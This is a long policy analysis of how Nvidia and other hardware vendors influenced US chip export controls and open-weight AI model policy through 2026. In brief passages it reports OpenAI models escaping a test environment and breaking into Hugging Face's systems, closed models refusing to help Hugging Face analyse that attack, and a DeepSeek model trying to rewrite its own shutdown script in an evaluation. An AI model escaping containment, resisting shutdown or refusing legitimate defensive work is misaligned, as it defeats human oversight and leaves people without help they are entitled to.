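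Two days later, Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also said he had not told Nvidia's board about the relationship (Associated Press' *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions at contentious Senate hearing* (2026)).

The scandal quickly won the bills more support. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that a consensus was developing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The scandal also drew attention to the Commerce Department, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to protect relations with China. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized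 a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

### The remote-access rule

Export controls had mostly covered the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company could legally rent time on restricted chips in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, effective immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify the final users. The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)).

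Since Chinese companies develop the best open-weight models, the rule could slow the release of such models even though it does not regulate them.

The rule came out days after Huang resigned, but officials had probably started work on it before then. The House had already passed a bill to control remote access, and a complicated licensing rule usually takes more than a week to write. The scandal may have sped up a decision that was already likely.

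### What is in the defence bill

On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding the three bills to the final defence package. Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which is based partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The table uses Faisal's description of the final terms.

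| Bill | What it would do | How negotiators softened it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, let Congress review licences for other advanced chips, and limit remote access | Shortened the ban from two years |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Seem to have added inventory monitoring as an alternative |
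| MATCH Act | Restrict Chinese access to chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to match US controls | Replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement for US permission |

As of 4 December, Congress had not published or passed the final package. Al-Eqtisadiah notes that the White House often asks for last-minute changes at this stage. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects Trump to accept almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending (Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026)).

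FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the AI Overwatch Act, explains that the act would give Congress 30 days to block a licence by enacting a joint resolution, as it can with arms sales. This power may be weaker than it sounds, because the president can veto such a resolution and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way.

The bill's technical definitions could matter more to Nvidia. Banks's April text puts chips that score 21,000 or more in its strictest category, which includes Blackwell but not the H200. But for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, that category starts at 4,800, or lower for dense chips, so Nvidia could not design a new chip that scored 20,000 and sell it to China. The text also covers chips with memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second or more, so a chip like the H20 would need a licence even if its processing score stayed below the old limits. If these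 definitions are in the final version, Congress will have closed both gaps that Nvidia used after 2022.

### Did Nvidia cause the changes?

The four checks for vendor influence give different results for different decisions.

| Decision | Did Nvidia want something different from the first proposal? | What did Nvidia do? | Did policy move its way? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule | Yes | Criticized it publicly | Yes | A new president, foreign complaints and Gulf deals |
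| Return of the H20 | Yes | Huang met Trump | Yes | Trade talks over rare earths |
| Removal of the GAIN AI Act | Yes | Lobbied and campaigned publicly | Yes | Trump's wish to keep control of trade policy |
| Approval of the H200 | Yes | Argued for sales to China | Yes | The trade truce and a 25% share for the government |
| Softer terms in the 2026 bills | Yes | Opposed them through its trade group and, reportedly, at the White House | Slightly | Ordinary bargaining and allied governments' objections |

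The GAIN AI Act is the clearest case of a chip maker shaping export limits. Nvidia opposed one provision, and the White House reportedly took the company's side after it protested. Congress removed that provision but kept other measures against China. Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Nvidia spent about that much on all federal lobbying in 2025, so Banks probably overstated how much went towards his bill, but the company did not need to outspend its opponents if it could persuade the president.

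The evidence on the H200 is also fairly strong, because Nvidia's general counsel says a senior Commerce official asked for his help with the terms of such sales. The softer terms of 2026 are weaker evidence. Senators shortened the Blackwell ban in July, so the September letter can't explain that change, although companies had objected earlier. The change to the MATCH Act mainly helps ASML, and the Dutch government had lobbied on its behalf.

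### Did public attention defeat Nvidia?

Companies are thought to have the most influence on issues that few voters follow, and the outcomes in December 2025 and December 2026 seem to fit that pattern. In both years, a chip measure that Nvidia opposed reached the final negotiations over the defence bill. Nvidia got the 2025 measure removed. A scandal then put chip exports on the evening news, and in 2026 three measures survived. Lawmakers and campaigners told Reuters in November that the scandal had made the bills more likely to pass (Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026)).

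The earlier record fits less well. Few voters noticed the export rules of 2022 and 2023, yet both times Nvidia lost the right to sell its best chips in China. The three bills had also been added to the Senate's draft four months before the scandal. Their progress in July did not guarantee that they would pass, since the GAIN AI Act had got that far without becoming law. But Congress had already turned against Nvidia's position after Trump approved H200 exports.

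Besides attracting attention, the scandal gave legislators specific reasons to doubt both Nvidia's checks on its customers and the Commerce Department's supervision of Nvidia. Publicity about something less relevant to chip exports might not have helped the bills as much.

By then, Nvidia also had less reason to use its political influence to protect its sales in China, because they had become a small share of its revenue. China and Hong Kong had supplied about a fifth of revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2023. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China, about 2% of its revenue, and told investors to expect nothing from the country in future.

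Nvidia's results depended more on who made the decision than on public attention. Nvidia lost when security officials under Biden wrote the rules, and won several times when Trump could decide personally. Support from other companies made less difference. Nvidia defeated the GAIN AI Act although Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported the bill, but failed to keep chip tracking out of the 2026 package even with help from OpenAI and Google's trade group.

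### Could security concerns explain the same record?

Concern about China's military explains why the US government restricted chips in 2022 and 2023, blocked the H20 in April 2025 and limited remote access in November 2026. It explains the reversals less well. The H20 did not change between April and July 2025, and giving the government a share of the revenue did not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military.

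Officials had a security argument for selling chips to China, which was that developers there who depended on Nvidia would be slower to switch to Huawei. That could justify allowing the H20, but it was just as true when they banned the chip, so trade diplomacy better explains the timing. A president who cared about both security and a deal with Xi Jinping might have made most of the same decisions without hearing from Nvidia.

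The removal of the GAIN AI Act is harder to explain without Nvidia's influence. The measure would still have let Trump offer chips to China once American buyers had enough, and the White House reportedly opposed it only after Nvidia protested. Nvidia's engineers also had a lot to do with how long the H20 remained exportable under Biden.

Security concerns still limited what Nvidia could win. The company wanted to sell China a scaled-down Blackwell chip, the B30A, but The Information reported in November 2025 that the White House would not allow it. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips. Nvidia's access to him helped move the limit from the H20 to the much faster H200, but not to Blackwell, the next generation. The AI Overwatch Act would put the Blackwell ban into law for at least 18 months, and Nvidia could not change that law by persuading the president alone.

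## Did hardware vendors keep open-weight models unrestricted?

By early December 2026, the US government had not restricted the release of open-weight models or stopped American companies from using Chinese ones. Nvidia campaigned openly for that result in the summer of 2026, with support from AMD, Intel, Dell and Lenovo. But officials had been making the same choice since 2024, mostly without much pressure from hardware vendors, and hundreds of other companies wanted it too.

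### Decisions from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. Two months later IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. Its more than 50 founding members included AMD, Intel and Dell, but not Nvidia. The alliance also wanted better software for running AI on different makers' chips, which would help AMD and Intel win customers who use Nvidia's CUDA.

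In July 2024, the Commerce Department published its findings on how much risk open weights added beyond that of closed models and other existing tools, such as search engines. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks. Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face were more prominent in this debate than any chip designer.

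California's legislature went further that summer and passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Its sponsor limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but open-weight developers still feared liability for versions that other people had altered. The AI Alliance, whose members include AMD, Intel and Dell, opposed the bill, but the best-known opponents were Meta, Google, OpenAI and venture capital firms. Governor Gavin Newsom's main reason for vetoing it in September 2024 had little to do with open weights. He objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

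The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation rules. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would pass that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Leading developers now commonly train on that much text, so the exemption mostly helps weaker models. Hardware vendors played no prominent part in the debate over these rules. GitHub, Hugging Face and Creative Commons had asked for lighter rules on open source, and the French government defended Mistral, a domestic developer of open-weight models.

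In January 2025, Biden's AI Diffusion Rule put export controls on model weights for the first time. The controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They exempted all published weights, as well as any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since there was little point in guarding a model when foreigners could download a better one. Nvidia attacked the rule because it limited chip sales. It had no need to defend open weights because the rule already exempted them.

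In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to encourage open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology. Meta, IBM and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had asked for such support. In the same plan, the administration told officials to explore location checks for advanced chips, an idea Nvidia disliked, so the company did not get everything it wanted.

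### Proposals that officials dropped in 2025

Some officials were meanwhile working on restrictions for Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025:

- The Commerce Department could have put several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office could have published a warning about Chinese labs.
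- An executive order could have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department could have used its powers over technology supply chains, and it circulated draft rules for doing so.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. Axios names Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as an important voice on that side. It does not mention Nvidia or any other hardware vendor. A vendor could still have spoken to Krishnan privately, but his earlier career gives him reasons of his own to favour open models.

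The pressure for restrictions came partly from closed labs. OpenAI urged the government in March 2025 to consider banning models produced in China, and Gizmodo noted that a House committee used OpenAI's testimony in a critical report on DeepSeek. One of Axios' sources said leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. If so, about four to six attempts had failed in Trump's first 18 months, before Nvidia's public campaign began. The source was close to an administration with strong views on the closed labs, so the figure may be exaggerated.

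### Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best closed models at a much lower price. Krishnan and some of his allies had left the White House by then, and Axios reported on 20 July that the push for restrictions was gaining strength again.

The following day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was examining Chinese models for stolen American technology and might impose sanctions. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, that is, by training K3 on Fable's outputs. But he also wrote that week that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). The administration was considering punishing Chinese companies for how they had built their models,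 but it was not moving to restrict open release.

Officials also had less reason to hurry after the British and American governments' AI testing institutes reported on 23 July that K3's hacking abilities were well below those of other leading models.

On 21 July, Jensen Huang said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. He dismissed the fear that a downloaded model gives Beijing hidden access, arguing that a company can run the model in a sealed-off environment and control what it reaches. This isolation protects against a model that tries to contact its maker, but less so against one that writes subtly insecure code, which a company might copy into its own products. Huang also made his commercial interest plain, saying that free AI "should be great for chips".

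Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on 24 July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. He added that Beijing was apparently considering export limits on open weights too.

### The letter of 24 July

That day 25 companies and organizations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories made four main arguments for open-weight models:

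1. Start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses can build on them without training a model or paying the highest prices for every task.
2. They create competition among model developers, and also among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications.
3. Customers keep control of their data and do not depend on one provider.
4. Many researchers can examine them and find weaknesses, whereas a few closed models would be "single points of failure".

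The letter's signatories also admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories responded that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions", pay for shared datasets and testing, and give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which would also increase demand for chips.

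They wanted officials to use targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models and to leave ordinary distillation alone, which was close to what Kratsios had said. The letter never mentions China, although the restriction officials were discussing was a ban on Chinese models.

A recent incident gave both sides evidence about security. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment that month and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that closed commercial models refused, for security reasons, to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used open models instead. The case supports the letter's point about defenders. It also shows what a capable model can do when nobody is controlling it, and a developer can't switch off other people's copies of an open-weight model.

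Accounts differ on who organized the letter. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, credits both Nvidia and Microsoft, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft "shepherded" it. Huang gave it the most publicity by sharing it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views. Nearly 200 start-ups had made the same request to the White House the day before the letter, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*.

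### Who signed

None of the 25 original signatories mainly sold access to a leading closed model. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories around when Anthropic responded on 27 July, and Willison counted 235 on 2 August. On 3 August, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270.

The final list has 273 names. The table puts each under its main business, so the larger numbers are approximate.

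| Main business | Signatories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 5 | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Groq, SambaNova |
| Servers and PCs | 3 | Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo |
| Renting out computing power or hosting models | About 20 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave, Together AI |
| Developing models | About 20 | Meta, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere, Reflection |
| Investment | About 10 | Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, 1789 Capital |
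| Other software and services, and non-profits | More than 200 | DoorDash, Uber, Notion, the Linux Foundation |

Companies that mainly sell computers or AI chips make up 3% of the signatories. Several others, including IBM, Cisco and Nokia, also sell hardware, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. But most signatories build software with AI models, and they wanted cheap models regardless of the effect on chip sales.

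The companies that did not sign include Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung, Arm, the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix, and the PC maker HP (separate from the server company Hewlett Packard Enterprise since 2015). Whether a company signed roughly matches how much it has at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Dell would lose the most if new open-weight models stopped appearing, and all three signed. Apple would lose little. HP and Qualcomm would lose somewhat more, but neither depends on AI data centres the way Nvidia, AMD and Dell do.

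A company that stayed off the list did not necessarily favour restrictions. Apple rarely signs other companies' letters, and HP may have been content to let Nvidia do the work, as Olson's theory would predict. Signing a letter also takes little effort. Of the eight hardware companies in the table, only Nvidia and Dell signed on the first day, and there is little public sign that the other six did much more than add their names.

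Nvidia did much more. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its founding members included Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the start-up Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies. The next day Huang was in Washington to discuss open models with Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026).

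### Anthropic's position

Anthropic was the only leading American lab that refused to sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

Amodei's greater fear was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it for conquest or repression. Whether it released the weights would make no difference, because the most dangerous model might be one it kept secret. His other fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thought open-weight models might be riskier than closed ones in this respect, since nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But a ban on American companies would not help, because attackers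 are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He asked for three measures instead: no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that someone might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to deliver.

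Nvidia and Anthropic therefore disagreed less about open weights than the publicity suggested. They disagreed most sharply over chip exports, where Amodei's first measure would directly reduce Nvidia's sales. Compulsory testing would affect Moonshot or Meta more than Nvidia, although Nvidia would have to test its own Nemotron models if they became capable enough.

TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that lobbyists were urging Washington to treat open models as a security threat. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of asking the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Axios that he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with the administration, and OpenAI signed the letter within days.

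### A stricter rule for a closed model

The government was willing to restrict American AI that summer. After the White House identified a security vulnerability involving Anthropic's models, whose seriousness Anthropic disputed, officials imposed export controls that forced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)). Willison thought this made it reasonable to fear limits on open models.

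Vendor pressure can't easily explain why the government treated open and closed models differently, because Huang opposed limits on both. In his July interview he said that Mythos should be available to everyone and that "holding Anthropic back" did not benefit the United States. Nvidia also owns shares in Anthropic and sells chips that Anthropic's models run on.

Ease of enforcement is a better explanation. Anthropic runs Fable on servers it controls, so officials could get the model taken offline by acting against one American company. They could not have taken Kimi K3 offline after people had downloaded it. Anthropic was also on bad terms with the administration, which had blacklisted it at the Pentagon in February after a dispute over military uses of Claude.

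The administration's voluntary review system made the same distinction. Semafor reports that the system launched on 2 July under an executive order, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke of both securing and strengthening open-source software. By August the White House had a framework that let companies submit closed models for review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework stated that it should not be read as restricting open models after release. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as K3. An unnamed source said the framework relies on companies that want the government's goodwill, which China does not care about.

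### From August to December

Congress and the administration then looked for ways to discourage Chinese models without banning them. In September members of Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people said officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models while avoiding new restrictions "that could anger industry or Beijing" (AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)). It was not clear how much support the plan had. Reuters also noted that officials had so far not punished any Chinese AI company,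 so the Entity List decisions that Uren had expected in July had not come.

On 20 November, House committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar published the results of an investigation they began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it.

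The comparison is limited because a phone company that removes Huawei equipment has to buy and install new machines, whereas a company can often switch AI models by changing its software. Switching is harder once a company has retrained a model on its own data or built products around it, as Anysphere did with a version of Kimi.

The chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted to build up American open models, a goal Nvidia supports. They did not call for Americans to stop publishing weights.

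Huang defended open models again on 1 December, in the private House interview about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* (Ahmed, 2026) treats the future of open-weight AI as a main theme of his statement. Huang told the committees that Americans should be able to use open and closed models that had been rigorously evaluated, had suitable safety protections and met American legal and security requirements (EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026)). In July he had said simply that excellent open models "should be used". The December conditions are closer to Amodei's proposal for testing, though Huang did not say who should evaluate the models or whether the law should require it.

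### The four checks

The checks for vendor influence give a weak result for 2025 and a somewhat stronger one for 2026.

| Check | Proposals in 2025 | Push for a ban in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did vendors want something different from what officials proposed? | Probably | Yes |
| Did they act? | Little public sign of it | Yes, through interviews, the letter, a new alliance and meetings |
| Did policy move their way afterwards? | Yes, officials dropped all four | Yes, there was no ban by early December |
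| Do other causes explain it? | Largely, since White House advisers already favoured open models | Largely, since many companies objected and the same advisers' views still had support |

Some officials had proposed a ban that vendors opposed, but the administration's published policy since July 2025 was to encourage open weights. The vendors were defending that policy against a faction inside the government. Earlier attempts at a ban had also failed, so the failure of the July push is only weak evidence that vendors had influence.

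Direct evidence of Nvidia's influence comes mostly from Huang's access to politicians. Quartz (2026) reports that he went to Beijing with Trump in May. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that he had attended a private dinner with Republican senators after declining to testify in public in June (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators*). No public record exists of what he said about open weights on either occasion.

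Reuters' account of Huang's reinstatement in November is stronger evidence. If Trump and Vance believed that only Huang protected American open-weight models, they took Nvidia's role seriously. But they may have valued him because they already supported open models. The account also concerns American models, while the restrictions under discussion targeted Chinese ones.

### Companies that already use the models

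By 2026 a ban would have disrupted many American businesses. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of businesses, but the House chairmen also found Chinese models in wide use across the economy. A federal website had also used a Qwen model to search proposed regulations.

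The models had also spread abroad. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face by March. These derivatives make it harder to decide what a ban on "Chinese models" would cover, because an American company might have retrained Qwen until it behaved quite differently, as Thomson Reuters says it has done.

In a letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged that companies had good commercial reasons for using Chinese models, which can offer strong performance, lower costs and more freedom to customize (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)). DoorDash and SpaceX, which had bought Anysphere, signed the July letter, but Airbnb did not.

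These users could probably have made a ban harder to impose even without Nvidia's help. They employ people in many congressional districts, and a ban would have raised their costs directly. Nvidia's loss would have been less certain, because a company that stopped using Kimi might have switched to a closed model that also runs on Nvidia's chips.

### Investors and model developers

Venture capital firms had opposed limits on open models since the fight over SB 1047, well before Nvidia's campaign. They own shares in many start-ups that cannot afford to train a large model, and they are well connected in this White House. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he advised Trump, and Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. In 2024, Donald Trump Jr. became a partner at 1789 Capital, another signatory.

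A general restriction on open weights would hurt American developers of open models such as Meta and Reflection, but a ban on only their Chinese competitors might bring them customers. Both companies signed a letter against "premature restrictions" that did not specifically address Chinese models, so their signatures are clearer evidence that they oppose a general restriction than that they oppose a ban on Chinese models.

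Nvidia also belongs partly to this group, since it publishes Nemotron and invests in Reflection. A ban on Chinese models would have removed some of its rivals, but Huang defended those models anyway. This suggests that chip sales and his wider relations with China mattered more to him than Nemotron's market share.

### The White House and Beijing

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Sacks had warned for years that big labs might use safety rules to shut out smaller competitors. Nvidia's arguments may have reinforced this opinion but did not create it.

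Relations with China gave Trump another reason to wait. He visited Beijing in May and received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. Adding Moonshot or Alibaba to the Entity List between those meetings could have upset the trade truce. This would explain why Bessent's July threats had led to no sanctions by November. It would also explain why officials were then considering a disclosure rule, which would embarrass American companies without formally punishing Chinese ones.

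Fear of Beijing's reaction does not fully explain why the administration did not ban American use of Chinese companies' free models. In November, it limited those companies' remote access to advanced chips, which probably hurt them more than such a ban would have. Officials may have thought the chip rule's security benefit was large enough to justify the quarrel.

### Enforcement

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* argued that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true for individuals, who can copy a file privately, but a ban would be easier to enforce against large companies, because they have lawyers, auditors and employees who might report them.

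The tools available to officials did not fit the problem well. The Entity List mainly controls what people send to a listed company, and someone who downloads a free model may send the company nothing. Much of a listing's effect would have come from cautious lawyers advising clients to avoid the model. The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, fit better. But Kaspersky sold its software and sent regular updates, which gave officials a transaction to prohibit, whereas a company can download Kimi from an American website without any contact with Moonshot.

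These difficulties existed regardless of what vendors wanted. They help explain why proposals kept moving towards disclosure and federal purchasing, where the government can act on a company it already deals with.

### What the evidence cannot separate

The July letter makes it almost impossible to measure Nvidia's influence separately from its allies'. Microsoft, Meta, investors and software companies made the same request in the same letter, and policy then stayed as they all wanted. When Reuters' sources said that officials did not want to anger "industry", they could have meant Nvidia, Airbnb or both.

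The November scandal weakened Nvidia in Congress, so it partly tests whether the company was the main obstacle to restrictions on open weights. If it was, legislators might have been expected to revive those restrictions afterwards. They did move against Nvidia's chip exports, but on Chinese models the House chairmen still limited themselves to federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. This suggests that other companies' interests and the practical difficulties mattered at least as much. However, only a few weeks had passed by early December, and Nvidia still had its most important ally, the president.

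Public records also do not show why the 2025 proposals failed. Federal lobbying reports do not show whether Nvidia discussed them, and Axios relied on unnamed officials and people close to the administration. Drafts of the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules, with dated comments from companies and officials, could show whether a vendor intervened before Krishnan and his colleagues decided.

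## Which open-weight policies could pass, given what the vendors want?

Rules that make developers test their models or publish safety information have a much better chance of passing than rules that stop people from releasing or running models. Hardware vendors are one reason, and earlier fights over technology give some idea of what they resist. The table's ratings of public attention are judgements.

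| Case | Who would pay | Public attention | Divisions within industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip and key escrow, 1993–98 | Makers of phones, computers and software, and their users | Fairly high | Some hardware makers agreed to develop key recovery | Government gave up |
| Encryption export limits, to 1999 | Software and computer exporters | Raised by the companies' own advertising | Few by 1998 | Government lifted most of them |
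| Computer export thresholds, 1992–2002 | Computer makers | Low, except after sales to weapons laboratories | Few | Government kept raising them |
| V-chip, 1996 | Television makers and broadcasters | High | Networks fought harder than television makers | Passed |
| Hollings bill, 2002 | Makers of PCs and chips, and their customers | Moderate | Computer companies united against film studios | Died in committee |
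| Anti-theft switch, 2014 | Phone makers and mobile networks | High in California | Apple already had one | Passed |
| Common charger, 2022 | Mostly Apple | Moderate | Most other makers already used USB-C | Passed |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Nvidia and AMD | Low | Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported it | Removed from the defence bill |
| Chip export bills, 2026 | Nvidia, AMD and makers of chipmaking machines | High after the Megaspeed scandal | Few, though Anthropic stayed out of the lobbying | In the defence package, not yet law |

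Some patterns appear in more than one of the nine cases, but nine cases can't prove a rule, and most of these were chosen because they are well known.

The device mandates that passed took little away from owners, unlike the Clipper chip and the Hollings bill.

Division among makers of the same product helped the anti-theft switch and charger requirements, because nobody could call them impractical when big makers already met them. Support from a vendor's customers helped the GAIN AI Act less.

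Fixed technical limits did not work well for long. Officials raised the computer threshold seven times between 1994 and 2002, and Nvidia designed new chips to fit the limits of 2022 and 2023.

Vendors facing a mandate have often offered something milder. Encryption companies suggested a technical centre for the police, computer companies proposed voluntary copy protection, and Nvidia announced its own tracking software. A government that wants a modest rule can sometimes start from such an offer.

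The effects of public attention follow no clear pattern. It helped the V-chip and probably the chip bills of 2026, but the encryption companies bought advertisements to attract it.

### What each policy would cost the vendors

The costs and prospects below are judgements about the United States over the next year or two.

| Policy | Cost to data-centre chip designers and server makers | Cost to PC and phone makers | Prospects |
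|---|---|---|---|
| General ban on release | Large | Small for phones, large for AI workstations | Very poor |
| Testing capable models before release | Small | None at first | Fair |
| Compulsory delay before release | Moderate | Small | Poor |
| Duties on hosting sites | Small, but falls on Nvidia if it buys Hugging Face | None | Fair if narrow |
| Liability for developers | Small, mostly for Nvidia as a developer | Very small | Poor |
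| Federal purchasing ban on Chinese models | Very small | Very small | Good |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Very small | Very small | Fair |
| Transparency duties on large developers | Very small | None | Already law in three states |
| Public money for open models | A gain | A small gain | Good |
| Checks built into devices | Moderate | Large | Very poor |

### A general ban on release

A ban would make it illegal to publish the weights of models above some level of ability. It could stop American companies from releasing a dangerous model, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded, and Chinese companies could release better ones. Uren (2026) noted in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies believe governments can't keep AI's hacking abilities away from criminals.

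The legal position is uncertain. Courts treated Daniel Bernstein's source code as speech partly because programmers read it, but nobody can read weights that way. The president's emergency economic powers don't cover "informational materials", and judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's orders against TikTok.

Congress has more room to restrict Chinese models. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the US market. But the court was mainly concerned about China collecting Americans' data, and a downloaded model doesn't have to send data anywhere.

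A ban would also have few organized supporters. Nvidia, AMD and Dell would fight it alongside hundreds of software companies, and Anthropic, the lab that has pushed hardest for regulation, has come out against it.

### Testing before release

A testing rule would require a developer to give evaluators a model before anyone could download it. The evaluators would check whether it could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. They would have to test an open-weight model without its filters and after retraining it, because users can remove the filters and retrain the model themselves.

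A provider's safeguards can matter a great deal. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the safeguards and 12% with them.

About a week later, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which it approves online access and the release of weights separately. It tests every model it plans to release without the filters, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels for each area:

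- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight model already available. DeepSeek can release the weights after ordinary safety tests.
- **L2:** The model at least matches the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones. DeepSeek must do further analysis and add safeguards, and its ethics committee must approve the release.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek can release the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

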